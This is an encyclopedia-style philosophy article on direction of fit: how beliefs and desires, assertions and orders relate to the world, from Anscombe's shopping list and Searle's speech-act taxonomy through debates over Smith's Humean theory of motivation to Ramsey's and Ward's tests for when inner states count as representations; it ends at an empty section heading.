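# Direction of fit: how representations match, change and refer to the world

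## What does it mean for a representation to fit the world?

Philosophers use "direction of fit" for the difference between two ways a representation can relate to the world. A representation is any state or object that stands for something and can be assessed against it, such as a sentence, map, belief or plan. Some representations are meant to match how things are. If a map shows a bridge where the river has none, the cartographer should correct the map. Others are meant to change how things are. If a blueprint shows a porch and the house has none, the builder should change the house rather than the drawing. Beliefs and statements are like the map, while desires and orders are like the blueprint. Philosophers of language use the difference to sort kinds of utterance, and philosophers of mind use it to tell belief from desire. *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports* (Grano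 2026) examines whether it also explains why English speakers say they believe *that* it will rain but want it *to* rain.

The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match, but a mismatch is corrected differently in each case. If the shopper's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, he cannot put that right by changing the word to "margarine", because the mistake lies in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can fix it by changing the word. The shopper's mistake lies in what he did whether he wrote the list himself, so that it expresses an intention, or his wife gave it to him, so that it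 works as an order.

Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit", and the philosophers Richard Moran and Martin Stone argued in 2009 that the idea itself is missing from her book. Laitinen (2014), in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, answers that at least her example of shopping from a list contains it, because the items listed and the items bought stand in both relations, and only the priority between them changes. Still, Anscombe was more guarded than many who borrowed the example. If the list and the purchases differ, and this alone amounts to a mistake, she placed the mistake in the shopper's performance, not in "the world". A man who looks for shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, comes home without it, but he has made no mistake of performance.

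### The vocabulary

In the two lists, the ink on the paper is the *vehicle*, the physical thing that represents. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing of some neurons. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, either as being so or as something to be done. Here it is roughly that the man buys butter. Different vehicles can have the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who could express in Italian the same belief that an English speaker expresses with "the earth moves".

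Content usually has parts. The detective's entry is about a particular man, and the relation between a representation and what it is about is called *reference*. The entry also represents him as having bought butter, and representing a thing as having some feature is called *attribution*. Either can go wrong without the other. A detective who loses the shopper in a crowd and follows a stranger has a problem with reference, while one who follows the right man but mistakes margarine for butter has a problem with attribution.

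*Descriptive* representations are meant to match how things are, and *directive* representations are meant to bring something about. (Other writers call the first kind "indicative", "theoretical" or "mind-to-world", and the second "imperative", "practical" or "world-to-mind".) A descriptive representation has a *correctness condition*, which is how the world must be for it to be true or accurate. A directive one has a *satisfaction condition*, which is what must come about for it to be fulfilled. *Misrepresentation* is representing something as being a way it is not, and of the two lists, only the detective's can misrepresent. If the shopper buys margarine instead of butter, the "butter" on his own list is unfulfilled but not false.

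The hyphenated phrases are easy to read backwards. "Mind-to-world" is short for "mind-to-fit-world", but causes usually run the other way, from world to mind. For example, the butter in the basket causes the detective to write the word on the pad.

### Austin's phrase

The phrase "direction of fit" is older than Anscombe's book, and it first meant something else. J. L. Austin was the Oxford philosopher who began the modern study of speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as stating and promising. In *How to Talk*, Austin (1953) imagined a simple world in which every item belongs to exactly one type, and a language with a single form of sentence, as in "1227 is a rhombus". The numeral refers to an item, and the word "rhombus" has a sense, which Austin compares to a standard pattern. The sentence is satisfactory if the item's type matches that pattern. A speaker can misrefer by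 giving the wrong numeral, misname by giving the wrong word, or get both right and still be wrong about whether the type matches the pattern.

Austin found that even among assertions, the same sentence can do different jobs. If someone hands you a specimen and asks what it is, you fit a name to a given item when you say it is a daphnia, a water flea. If someone hands you a slide and asks you to find the daphnia in it, you fit an item to a given name. Austin called this a difference in direction of fit. It is like the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut. He crossed it with a second difference, the "onus of match", which concerns whether the speaker takes the item's type for granted and asks if the word's sense suits it, or takes the sense for granted and asks about the item. Someone who calls a colour "magenta" and takes it back on reflection was mistaken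 about the word's sense, while someone who misperceives the colour makes the other kind of error. The two differences together give four speech acts. All four are assertions, true or false in the ordinary way, so his scheme does not cover orders or desires.

### Searle's five classes

The American philosopher John Searle gave "direction of fit" its present meaning in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). He adapted Anscombe's shopping example and used the phrase for the difference between the shopper's list and the detective's. An illocutionary act is the act someone performs in saying something, and Searle separates its force from its content. "You will leave" can be a prediction or an order. The content is the same in both cases, but the force determines how that content is supposed to relate to the world. Searle lists twelve ways in which illocutionary acts differ and builds his taxonomy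 mainly on three: the point of the act, its direction of fit, and the state of mind it expresses.

| Class | Point | Direction of fit | State expressed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives (assertions) | Commit the speaker to something's being so | Words to world | Belief | State, conclude, boast |
| Directives | Get the hearer to do something | World to words | Want | Order, request, ask |
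| Commissives (commitments) | Commit the speaker to a future action | World to words | Intention | Promise, vow |
| Expressives | Express a state of mind about a presupposed fact | None | Varies with the act | Apologise, thank |
| Declarations | Make something so by declaring it so | Both | None | Appoint, resign, declare war |

"Directives" has a narrower meaning here than "directive" did above, which also covers promises because they too are meant to bring something about. Searle wanted to build the whole scheme on direction of fit but could not, because promises and requests have the same direction but differ in point. He considered treating a promise as a request to oneself, or a request as something that puts the hearer under an obligation, but could not make either work.

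Expressives have no direction of fit because they take the match between words and world for granted. Someone who apologises for stepping on your toe is trying neither to inform you that it happened nor to make it happen. Searle sees this reflected in English grammar, where one apologises *for stepping* on a toe, not *that* one stepped on it.

Declarations are unusual because making one successfully produces the match between words and world. If the right person says "You're fired" in the right circumstances, you are fired. This normally takes an institution, such as a company, a church or a state, in which the speaker holds a suitable position. The exceptions are acts that concern language itself, such as defining a term, and God's "Let there be light". Some declarations also make a factual claim. An umpire who calls a runner out makes a claim that the replay may refute, so the umpire can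 lie in making the call, which a ruler declaring war cannot do. But if the call survives appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of baseball, even if the claim was false.

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle extended the scheme from speech to the mind. He treats a mental state as a content held in a psychological mode. The content determines what would satisfy the state, and the mode determines its direction of fit. Belief has the mind-to-world direction, desire and intention have the world-to-mind direction, and some states, like apologies in speech, have none. Although the structure is easier to see in speech, he argues that speech acts get their power to represent from mental states.

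Perception has the same direction of fit as belief, and intention the same as desire, but perception and intention also have a causal condition. A belief that the window is open is true whenever the window is open, but a visual experience of the open window is satisfied only if the open window causes it. A gust of wind can fulfil your desire that the window be open, but not your intention to open it, because an intention is satisfied only if it helps to bring about what you intended. This causal condition applies to states with either direction of fit, and, as Laitinen argues, the appeal of the "double" direction of declarations comes partly from confusing direction of fit with causation.

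### Can one representation have both directions?

By 2010 Searle held that money, marriages and presidencies exist because people represent them as existing, in speech or thought, and that these representations have both directions of fit, as declarations do. Laitinen objects that nothing can have both directions of fit towards the same content, though he does not dispute that people create institutions in roughly this way.

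When there are bananas in the basket, the belief that there are and the desire that there should be are both successful, and the match doesn't show which is which. A direction of fit can therefore show itself only in a mismatch, real or imagined. Each direction has a right way to repair the mismatch and a wrong one. If the shopping list has "bananas" on it and the basket has none, the right repair is to add bananas. Crossing out the word would also make the two agree, but it would be the wrong repair. If the detective's record has the same mismatch, the right repair is to cross out the word, and adding bananas would be wrong. If one list had both directions, the mismatch would require both crossing out the word and adding bananas. The basket would then hold bananas that the list lacks. This new mismatch would again require both changes, which would bring back the old one, and so on without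 end. Some philosophers define the directions by how states tend to change, not by how they should. On that definition, Laitinen says, the two tendencies cancel each other out.

A list has a direction of fit because one of the two possible repairs to a mismatch is wrong. If a list had both directions, each repair would be both called for and wrong. Allowing either repair, provided nobody makes both, doesn't solve the problem, because neither repair would then be wrong and the list would lose what gave it a direction.

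Another answer is that declarations cannot fail, so a mismatch never arises. On this view, a priest whose authority ran out the day before the wedding has performed no marriage at all, rather than a faulty one. Laitinen grants this for the sake of argument and replies with two imaginary gods, one whose beliefs are never false and one whose desires never go unfulfilled. The first god still has beliefs and the second still has desires, and the difference lies in whether the mental state or the world ought to change if, impossibly, the two did not match. For a declaration with both directions of fit, the question of which ought to change still has no sensible answer. Making something happen doesn't require a direction of fit either, since a stone can break a window without having one.

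In correspondence that Laitinen reports, Searle accepted that declarations can fail and said that the fault lies sometimes with the representation and sometimes with the world. This concedes the objection to one representation having two directions, but it suggests his best position, that a single utterance expresses two representations, each with one direction. The umpire's call fits this well. As a report it is false if the runner was safe, and as a ruling it fails if the umpire had no authority to make it, and either failure can happen without the other. Searle's notation had given such calls two separate arrows from the start. A plain appointment is a harder case, since "I appoint you chairman" reports no earlier fact, and it is not obvious what a descriptive half would add. The objection therefore seems right, but it does little damage to Searle's account, because a declaration can still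 make something so. It also doesn't apply to a signal that reports one thing and directs another, because the two directions then belong to different contents.

### Neural networks and language models

The activations of a neural network are also candidates for representations with a direction of fit, alongside lists, utterances and states of mind. A *neural network* is a computer program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are the network's *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over. A *language model* is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next.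 To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training by prediction, the developers run the model on existing text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. In training by reward, the model produces its own answers, a person or another program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Only the first method gives the model a right answer to copy. Both methods change the same weights, and the training method alone does not show whether a given activation is descriptive, directive or not a representation at all.

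## Can the difference between belief and desire be defined by direction of fit?

"Fit" is a metaphor, so a definition of belief and desire must replace it with something literal. The attempt philosophers discuss most is Michael Smith's, from *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), which he reworded in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Let *p* stand for any claim, such as "there is milk in the fridge". In the 1994 version, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not *p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure through such a perception, and it disposes its holder to bring it about that *p*. If you believe there is milk in the fridge and then see an empty shelf, you stop believing it. If you want there to be milk there, you go on wanting it and perhaps walk to the shop.

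Smith offers this as a rough statement of part of a difference in *functional role*, meaning the causes and effects that make a mental state the kind of state it is. According to Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Smith leaves out the word "should" because he planned to use belief and desire to explain what it is to judge what one should do. That explanation would have been circular if his account of belief and desire had already relied on "should".

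### The argument about motivation

Smith wanted the definition to support the *Humean theory of motivation*, named after David Hume, which says that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. People who believe the building is on fire head for the exits, but according to Humeans they do so only because they also want to stay alive. The theory matters most in ethics. Immanuel Kant thought that the bare judgement that an act is right could move a person to do it, as Holton (2009) notes in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*. If the Humeans are right, someone who believes she ought to keep a promise won't act on that belief unless she also has a suitable desire, such as the desire to do what is right.

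Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out the steps of Smith's argument, which come to this:

1. To have a motivating reason (a state that explains why one acts) is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state with which the world must fit.
3. To be in a state with which the world must fit is to desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire.

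The definition supports step 3, which would fail if a belief could have desire's direction of fit as well as its own. Smith calls such a state incoherent, because it would tend both to cease and to endure when the person perceives that not p. Bromwich accepts this where both directions concern the same content, but she argues that they can concern different contents. For example, a woman who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she met a decisive reason to think it false. The belief also disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong, and this does not conflict with her tendency to give up the belief.

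Smith then appeals to plausibility. He says depression can remove people's motivation while leaving their moral views intact, so the view and the motivation must be separate states. Bromwich replies that he assumes this without argument, and she cites clinical studies in which depressed people also think irrationally and see themselves and their future too negatively. But those studies do not show that depressed people lose their moral beliefs, so the example of depression gives little support to either side.

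### Sobel and Copp's objections

The definition has problems even if we set moral beliefs aside. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give examples of beliefs and desires that do not behave as Smith requires.

Fred sees black storm clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will not rain. Nicole grants that the evil in the world makes it appear that God does not exist, but remains sure that God does. Sobel and Copp suggest that, by Smith's definition, Fred and Nicole would have to be wishing rather than believing. A defender of the definition can answer that a tendency need not show itself every time. Law gives the example of sugar, which is soluble even though a spoonful will not dissolve in water already saturated with it. Something may similarly be blocking the tendency of Fred's belief, which would probably show once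 he felt the rain. Nicole's case is harder because she faces an argument, and Smith's definition mentions only perceptions.

Beliefs about arithmetic show that gap more clearly. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. Stretching "perception" to include the results of calculations would cover someone who believes that 17 × 23 is 381 and gives up the belief after checking, but it would not cover Jim. Smith cannot treat Jim as a rare exception because, as Law points out, Smith presents the tendency to give way to contrary perceptions as what makes a state a belief, so every belief must have it.

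Sobel and Copp's third case is a desire that behaves as a belief is supposed to. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but she drops any team that starts to lose, so her desire that they do well disappears when she sees them doing badly. Sobel and Copp answer that even if she really wants to support whichever team wins, she can do so only by wanting a particular team to win, and that desire still fades. Smith suggests elsewhere that some awkward desires show themselves in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with p as its prize. This doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to win a real contest, and nobody can hand out such a win as a prize. Law adds a more serious case from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women typically rated their health higher than men rated theirs, although it was no better by outside standards. Sen suggested that the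 women had adjusted to health care that was harder for them to get. On Law's reading, they had stopped desiring good care because they knew they would not receive it.

The natural repair is to drop endurance from the definition of desire and keep the disposition to act. Sue cheers for the 49ers while she wants them to win, and that is enough to make her state a desire, however soon it fades. But Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, observes that Smith's definition contains three tendencies: to cease on a contrary perception, to endure in spite of one, and to move the holder to act. Only the first two exclude each other, so a state could cease on a contrary perception and still move its holder to act while it lasts. Sue's fickle support looks like such a state. The repair therefore saves the definition from Sue's case but removes Smith's reason for saying that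 no belief could move its holder to act as a desire does.

Sobel and Copp's most general objection is to what Smith means by "perception". In ordinary usage, a driver who perceives *that* the road is wet also believes it is wet. If Smith means perception in this sense, his definition is circular, because it defines belief by its conflict with other beliefs. His 1994 wording, "a perception with the content that not p", avoids the circle, because a person can have such a perception and take it for an illusion. But such a perception need not create any tendency to stop believing that p. On a hot day the road ahead seems to have puddles on it, and an experienced driver has no inclination to stop believing that it is dry. Law makes the same point with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which short strokes at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. He measures the lines, adds the strokes,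 sees a difference in length and still believes there is none.

They also reject two ways of defending the definition. The first requires the perception to count as evidence that not p. But the perception will tend to dislodge a belief only if the person takes it to be evidence, and taking it to be evidence is itself a belief, so the definition would use belief to define belief. The second mentions only *some* state with the content that not p and leaves its kind open. A belief that p gives way to a belief that not p, while a desire that p can survive both that belief and a conflicting desire. But desires and intentions can give way to other states with opposing content. An intention to visit Paris tends to give way to a new desire not to go, and a desire to see Paris tends to give way to settled contentment with not having seen it.

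A defender does better to question whether the circularity is a problem. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone thought it obvious that Smith was not offering an analysis of belief, in which case Smith was free to use the concept. Even an analysis can explain several states together, as one explains "buyer" and "seller" together. It can include the rule that beliefs give way to contrary beliefs, provided that other links, to the senses and to behaviour, settle which states are the beliefs. Sobel and Copp argue against deriving the whole difference from direction of fit, but they allow that a richer account of functional roles might succeed.

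Defining the difference by causation alone would not work. David Velleman wrote that what a belief represents causes the belief, while a choice causes what it represents. Frost answers that a person's belief that they are a failure can help make them one, and that future events do not cause present beliefs about them.

### Definitions by norms and by intentions

Law remarks that many of the troublesome beliefs and desires are defective in some way, which suggests that the definition should concern how states ought to behave. Mark Platts gave the best-known statement of this view in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), though he had doubts about it. On this view, people should change their beliefs to fit the world and, "crudely", should change the world to fit their desires. The rule for desires is crude because nobody should change the world to fit a desire to murder. The rule for beliefs also needs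 qualifying. Law ought to go on believing that his two lines are equal, so beliefs ought to give way only to perceptions that one has no independent reason to doubt. He says this amounts to the familiar advice to proportion belief to the evidence. Sobel and Copp add that a rule about matching the world presupposes the difference between a state that can be true and one that can only be satisfied, which the definition was supposed to explain.

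In *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, Zangwill (2009) avoids this last problem by looking at "horizontal" relations among mental states instead of "vertical" relations between a state and the world. An experience as of p makes it rational to believe that p, and a desire that p makes it rational to intend that p. Zangwill holds that such norms are essential to what these states are. A person can be subject to a norm without complying with it or even tending to, so widespread irrationality is no objection, and Fred may simply believe what he should not. Zangwill's answer to the illusions is that someone who knows he is hallucinating a dagger still has *some* reason to believe that a dagger is there, but what he knows outweighs it.

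This improves on Smith's version, because an outweighed reason can exist even if the driver feels no pull. It works less well for Jim, since it is hard to say what an experience as of 2 + 2 equalling 4 would be. Sobel and Copp also have a deeper objection to every account of this type. They argue that certain norms apply to a state because it is a belief, just as murder is wrong because of what murder is. If so, a list of the norms leaves out the difference that explains them. Zangwill could still be right that these norms apply to every belief. But they apply to an unfamiliar state only if it is a belief, so anyone who has to work out whether it is one must look for the underlying difference.

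Humberstone, writing in 1992, looked for the source of the "ought" in people's own intentions. As Frost explains the proposal, a belief or desire is the kind of state it is partly because of a second-order intention, an intention about one's own attitudes. Humberstone wrote the two intentions like this, with B for "I believe that", W for "I want it to be that", ¬ for "not" and a slash for "given that":

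- Belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)
- Desire: Intend (p / Wp)

On Humberstone's account, a believer intends not to believe that p, given that p is false, while someone with a desire intends that p come about, given that he wants it. The "given that" clauses show what each person holds fixed, which is the facts for belief and the want for desire. But people can have desires they disown, as when an addict hates his craving and does not intend to satisfy it. Humberstone conceded that "intend" was too strong a word, but Frost complains that he never supplied a better one. The account is also circular, because it explains direction of fit by appeal to intentions, which themselves have the world-to-mind direction. It could also lead to a regress, since if a desire gets its direction from a second-order intention, that intention would seem to need a third-order one.

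Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, keeps the norms but changes where they apply. He argues that beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. This avoids the odd idea that the world is at fault when it doesn't match someone's desires. It also implies that every desire gives its holder some reason to act, which Frost thinks is too strong, though Gregory could allow that the reason is sometimes very weak. A harder problem is that beliefs also seem to give reasons to change the world. Someone who believes the kitchen is on fire, for example, seems to have a reason to fetch water. One could reply that the fire provides the reason and the belief is only a response to it. But one could equally say that the taste of a cake is the reason to eat it, and that wanting the cake is only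 a response to the taste. If that is right, desires do not give reasons any more than beliefs do, and Gregory's contrast between them fails.

### Two norms and two kinds of mistake

Law concludes that direction of fit is irrelevant to the argument about motivation. The norms for belief concern evidence, while the norms for desire concern prudence and morality, and one state can be subject to both. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. The evidence then gives you a reason to drop the belief, and prudence gives you a reason to keep it. These reasons do not contradict each other, because they involve different sorts of "ought". Law takes this to show that even a state with a single content can have both directions of fit, a possibility that Laitinen's argument about the bananas rules out. The example does not quite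 show this, because the money gives you a reason to keep the belief but no reason to bring pixies to the wall, which is what a desire for pixies would be about. Law is more convincing when he says that the Humean needs an argument that nothing can be both a belief and a desire, and that a difference in norms does not provide one.

Frost argues that the whole discussion rests on a misreading of Anscombe. Philosophers who use the phrase "direction of fit" picture a single relation, "ought to fit", which holds from mind to world in belief and from world to mind in desire. Frost denies that the two cases are symmetrical. Every belief is correct or incorrect, whatever it is about, but an intention is always an intention to *do* something, and Anscombe's man who finds no shark tackle in Oxford has done nothing that one could assess as good or bad shopping. It also makes little sense to require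 things of the world. If I say that last year's jeans ought to still fit me, I am being petulant, because jeans cannot notice what I want and adjust themselves.

Anscombe's own contrast was between mistakes of judgement and mistakes of performance. In one of her examples, a person says to herself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Her thumb may slip even though she knows which button is which, so her mistake need not come from a false belief. This counts against Humberstone's claim that every mistake of performance does. Being wrong about something is a state that lasts as long as the false belief does, whereas botching something is an event. So on Frost's reading, the counterpart of belief is action, not desire. Someone with a passing urge to kill out of curiosity makes no mistake by leaving it unfulfilled, and a mistake becomes possible only once he has decided to act on it.

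This is a convincing reading of Anscombe. Her shopping list expressed an intention or an order, and it was Searle and Platts who brought in desire. As an argument against direction of fit, it counts mainly against the idea that belief and desire are mirror images. Someone can give up that idea and still hold that beliefs and desires have different functions. Frost recommends something close to this, studying the differences directly without expecting symmetry.

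### How much a rough contrast can do

Milliken (2008), in *In a Fitter Direction*, would abandon the metaphor because it sends philosophers looking for a single fundamental contrast that is unlikely to exist. The track record of proposed definitions supports him, and so does the best attempt to define the contrast by something other than revision. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, notes that assuming and fantasising represent things as being a certain way, as belief does, but that nobody has to stop fantasising because the fantasy is false. He therefore defines direction of fit by the inferences a state can enter into. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", it follows that the professor is away. That conclusion does not follow from the order "Shut the office door!" and the same conditional. Beliefs work like the statement, and desires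 like the order. This definition covers Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4, since he can reason from it even if nothing could make him doubt it. But a man pretending to be Harry Potter can validly infer that Voldemort killed his parents, so the test does not separate belief from make-believe.

Each of these marks is typical of belief or of desire, but none defines the difference alone. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* states well a looser idea that survives, which is that direction of fit is a contrast between two roles that a state can play, and not fundamentally between belief and desire. A state plays the descriptive role so far as it responds to evidence about how things are and serves as a premise in reasoning, and the directive role so far as it moves its holder to bring something about. Smith comes close to this view in his notes, where, Frost reports, he says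 that he would rather speak of "patterns of dispositions" than of direction of fit. Sobel and Copp likewise expect belief and desire each to involve a variety of roles.

The rough contrast is enough for sorting states. Jim's view about arithmetic is a belief because he relies on it when he counts his change. If Fred leaves his umbrella at home and plans a picnic, he believes that it will stay dry, however he interprets the clouds. Sue's cheering shows a desire, although she stops when her team falls behind. In each case, the state lacks one typical tendency, but the others are enough to identify it. Some states will fall in between and cannot be classified this way, but the contrast still shows which tendencies to look for.

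The Humean argument requires that no state play both roles, but the rough contrast does not rule out a state that does, at least where the roles concern different contents. A definition of "belief" therefore cannot settle whether the belief that one ought to keep a promise can move a person without a separate desire, because that depends on how such beliefs work.

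## When is an inner state a representation and not just a cause?

Beliefs typically respond to how things are, and desires typically move people to act, but many things respond to the world or change it without representing anything. Antibodies respond to infections and the heart moves blood around the body, yet few people would say that an antibody reports an infection or that a heartbeat orders the blood to circulate. So before sorting inner states into descriptive and directive, we need a way to tell which of them are representations.

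The philosopher William Ramsey named this problem the "job description challenge". In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he holds that representations, like pumps, are defined by what they do. In the first chapter, he imagines a theorist who claims that some structure in the body is a pump but, when asked how it works, says only that it absorbs a chemical. Sponges also absorb things, so the theorist hasn't explained why the structure is a pump. Similarly, a scientist who calls a brain state a representation has to explain how it functions as one.

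Explaining what makes a state a representation is different from explaining where its content comes from. A compass needle stands for magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, and someone could understand that dependence without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. In a brain, the use is the hard part to explain, because there is nobody inside to read the state. Positing an inner reader would mean explaining how that reader understands what it reads. But if we require only that a state reliably respond to something, far too many things count as representations.

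### Detectors

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, uses Ramsey's example of the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections but does not have the job of representing them. Ramsey thinks that much of neuroscience overlooks this difference between responding to something and representing it. Researchers call a cell in the visual cortex an "edge detector" because it fires when an edge at a certain angle comes into view, and they say it represents the edge. For Ramsey, such a cell is only a relay. Something in the world triggers it, and it triggers other things in turn. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the point with automatic taps. The infrared sensor turns the water on when a hand comes near, doing the same job as the handle on an ordinary tap.

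The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a detector becomes a representation when learning or evolution gives it control of some behaviour *because* of what it responds to. Ramsey replies with the example of a tree that someone plants to shade a particular spot in the afternoon. The planter exploits the shadow's dependence on the sun's position, but only to keep cool. The shadow would represent the sun's position if someone used it as a sundial, but it doesn't when used only for shade, so exploiting a dependence is not enough to make something a representation.

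Many philosophers answer that a descriptive representation must be *decoupled* from the thing it represents, meaning that it can vary independently of that thing. In Ward's example, a mental state that represents a bagel must be able to occur when there is no bagel, as when someone imagines one, and also when the bagel looks different because the light has changed or something covers part of it. The first ability makes misrepresentation possible, since a state that could never occur without a bagel could never be wrong about one. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of perception, calls the second perceptual constancy. These abilities help an animal plan for absent things and recognise familiar ones in new conditions. Ward argues that calling such a state a representation is informative because it implies that something in the animal stays constant while the stimulus varies.

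Even edge detectors may pass this test. Morgan cites evidence that cells in the early visual cortex seem to be active when people picture something that is not in front of them.

Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, defends detectors in another way. He grants that reliable response occurs throughout nature, but argues that a detector becomes a *mental* representation under three conditions. It must belong to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, such as conversation or building. It must help guide that behaviour, partly by tracking the things the behaviour concerns. And it must have this role because of distinctively cognitive processing, such as adjusting the connections that led to an error. The immune system does not work like this. Rupert adds that nucleic acids are accepted as a genuine biological kind even though their bonds depend on electrostatic forces,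 which are also found everywhere.

The comparison with nucleic acids shows only that a common ingredient can have a special role. Ramsey's main complaint, as Rupert recognises, is that detectors do nothing special in the brain either. Rupert answers that an edge detector is not tied to one response. Someone who can see edges can see a table, and can then put a coffee cup on it or push it against the door to keep intruders out. This is a good reply to the charge that detectors are like the sensor in a tap. However, it fits his second condition only loosely, because putting down a cup is behaviour directed at a table rather than an edge.

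*Representation Re-construed* proposes a simpler restriction, counting detectors as representations only in systems that people construe as organisms. This excludes taps, but antibodies are harder to exclude because they belong to an organism, even if the immune system is not one.

Ramsey accepts inner models as representations but not detectors, and Morgan denies that the two differ in kind. One of Ramsey's models is an S-shaped groove inside a toy car. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which keeps the car on an S-shaped road. For Ramsey, the groove is a representation because it has the same structure as the road and the car steers by it. Morgan replies that detectors also share a structure with what they detect. The activity of a fruit fly's heat-sensing cells rises and falls with the temperature, and the fly uses it to avoid extreme heat. Even a dashboard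 oil light, which has only two states, is a measuring instrument that makes fewer distinctions than a fuel gauge. The toy car is an awkward case for Morgan's full claim that models and detectors are the same thing, because the groove doesn't respond to the road and so doesn't detect it. But Morgan's reply to Ramsey requires only that detectors are models. If shared structure and use are enough to make the groove a representation, they are enough for the fly's cells.

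On this view, creatures without minds have representations too. The plant *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and its internal clock lets it do this for several days without sunlight. Morgan counts the clock as a representation, and reports that Ramsey agreed in correspondence that plant clocks might qualify. Decoupling therefore does not show that a representation is mental. But the view excludes the clock of a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived for millions of years without sunlight. That clock has a period of 47 hours and still regulates the fish's metabolism, but it no longer responds to day and night or times anything by them, so it does not represent them.

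### Triggers and Ward's test

Nearly all of these examples are descriptive, and Ward's main contribution is to apply Ramsey's challenge to *directive states*, which shape what a system does. Desires and intentions are directive representations. Other directive states are only *triggers*, which reliably cause some behaviour without commanding it. Ward borrows the example of the heart from the philosopher Carolyn Price. Its contractions normally cause the blood to distribute oxygen and nutrients, but it would be very odd to say that they tell the blood to do so. Another example is the firing of a spinal motor neuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. The firing makes the muscle more likely to contract, but it does not represent the command "contract!"

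The test for descriptive states does not work for directive states. An intention to buy butter usually exists when there is no butter in the house, so the fact that it occurs without butter does not show that it is a representation. Ward instead proposes that a directive state must be decouplable from behaviour. It represents an outcome if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to bringing that outcome about and could do so through different behaviours.

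Suppose that a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a part of the brain that prepares movements, causes it to grasp things. The outcome is always a grasp, but the monkey uses different fingers for different objects, starts from different hand positions and adjusts its grip if the object is slippery. Saying that the state represents grasping explains how the monkey manages to grasp under such varied conditions. The state would still count as a representation if it had always produced the same movement, as long as it would produce a different one if the monkey lost a finger or something blocked its arm.

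An intention can pass the test at a much more abstract level. Someone who is missing one ingredient for dinner might go to the grocery store or the farmers' market, ask a neighbour or pick it in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. The intention leads to a different action in each case, but they still end up with the ingredient. The motor neuron fails the test because it can make its muscle contract in only one way, by releasing a chemical where the nerve meets the muscle. An ordinary causal explanation fully accounts for the contraction, so calling the neuron's signal a command would explain nothing more.

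The word "specific" excludes another group of states. A state's contribution to an outcome is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state would make small changes in the outcome. Throwing a ball requires balance, which depends on states in the cerebellum. Altering those states might make someone fall over, but it would not fine-tune the throw, so they do not represent throwing.

### Price's condition

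Price, in *Functions in Mind* (2001), had also asked when directive content helps to explain behaviour, and she answered that it shows why the behaviour was appropriate. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to block the sun. Since the movement has no fixed function, we can explain why it was appropriate only by mentioning the person's goal on that occasion. On one reading, Price therefore requires that the movements a state produces serve different functions at different times. The heart fails this condition because the blood's movement always has the same function.

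Ward's counterexample is the flagellum, the whip-like tail a bacterium swims with. Its movements sometimes take the bacterium away from danger and sometimes towards food or light, so their function varies. Price's condition would therefore imply that representations control the flagellum, however simple the bacterium is inside. But whether a state represents must depend at least partly on how the system works inside, and the variety of uses for a movement does not determine how the system works inside.

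Price may have meant the stronger claim that several different states can prompt the same movement, and that the movement's function depends on which state prompted it. Honeybees, for example, dance to direct other bees to nectar. Depending on the wind, the same flight movement can serve to reach different sites, with a different dance behind it in each case. This version takes account of the bee's inner workings, but it reverses Ward's test, because Price looks for many states behind one behaviour while Ward looks for many behaviours from one state. Ward also counts the dance as a directive representation, because it gets bees to a particular place by whatever flying the wind requires.

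Price and Ward disagree about an animal whose navigational system always takes it back to its birthplace to mate. Price says that the system's function never changes, so there is no goal to represent. Ward replies that the system might contain a state that makes the animal swim in water and fly in air, always towards its birthplace. Ward's argument is stronger, because that state would help to explain how the animal gets home, and it is hard to see why the lack of a second destination should matter.

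Price's condition also seems to leave out motor programs, the stored patterns that guide particular movements. A program for swallowing always serves the same function, yet it seems to specify what the muscles should do. This is less of a problem for Ward, because a program with a fixed function can still pass Ward's test. The program for signing one's name passes if it can work through the fingers on paper and through the whole arm at a blackboard. But a program that could produce only one rigid sequence of contractions would fail, however detailed the sequence, and Ward would have to say it is just an elaborate trigger.

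### Objections to Ward's test

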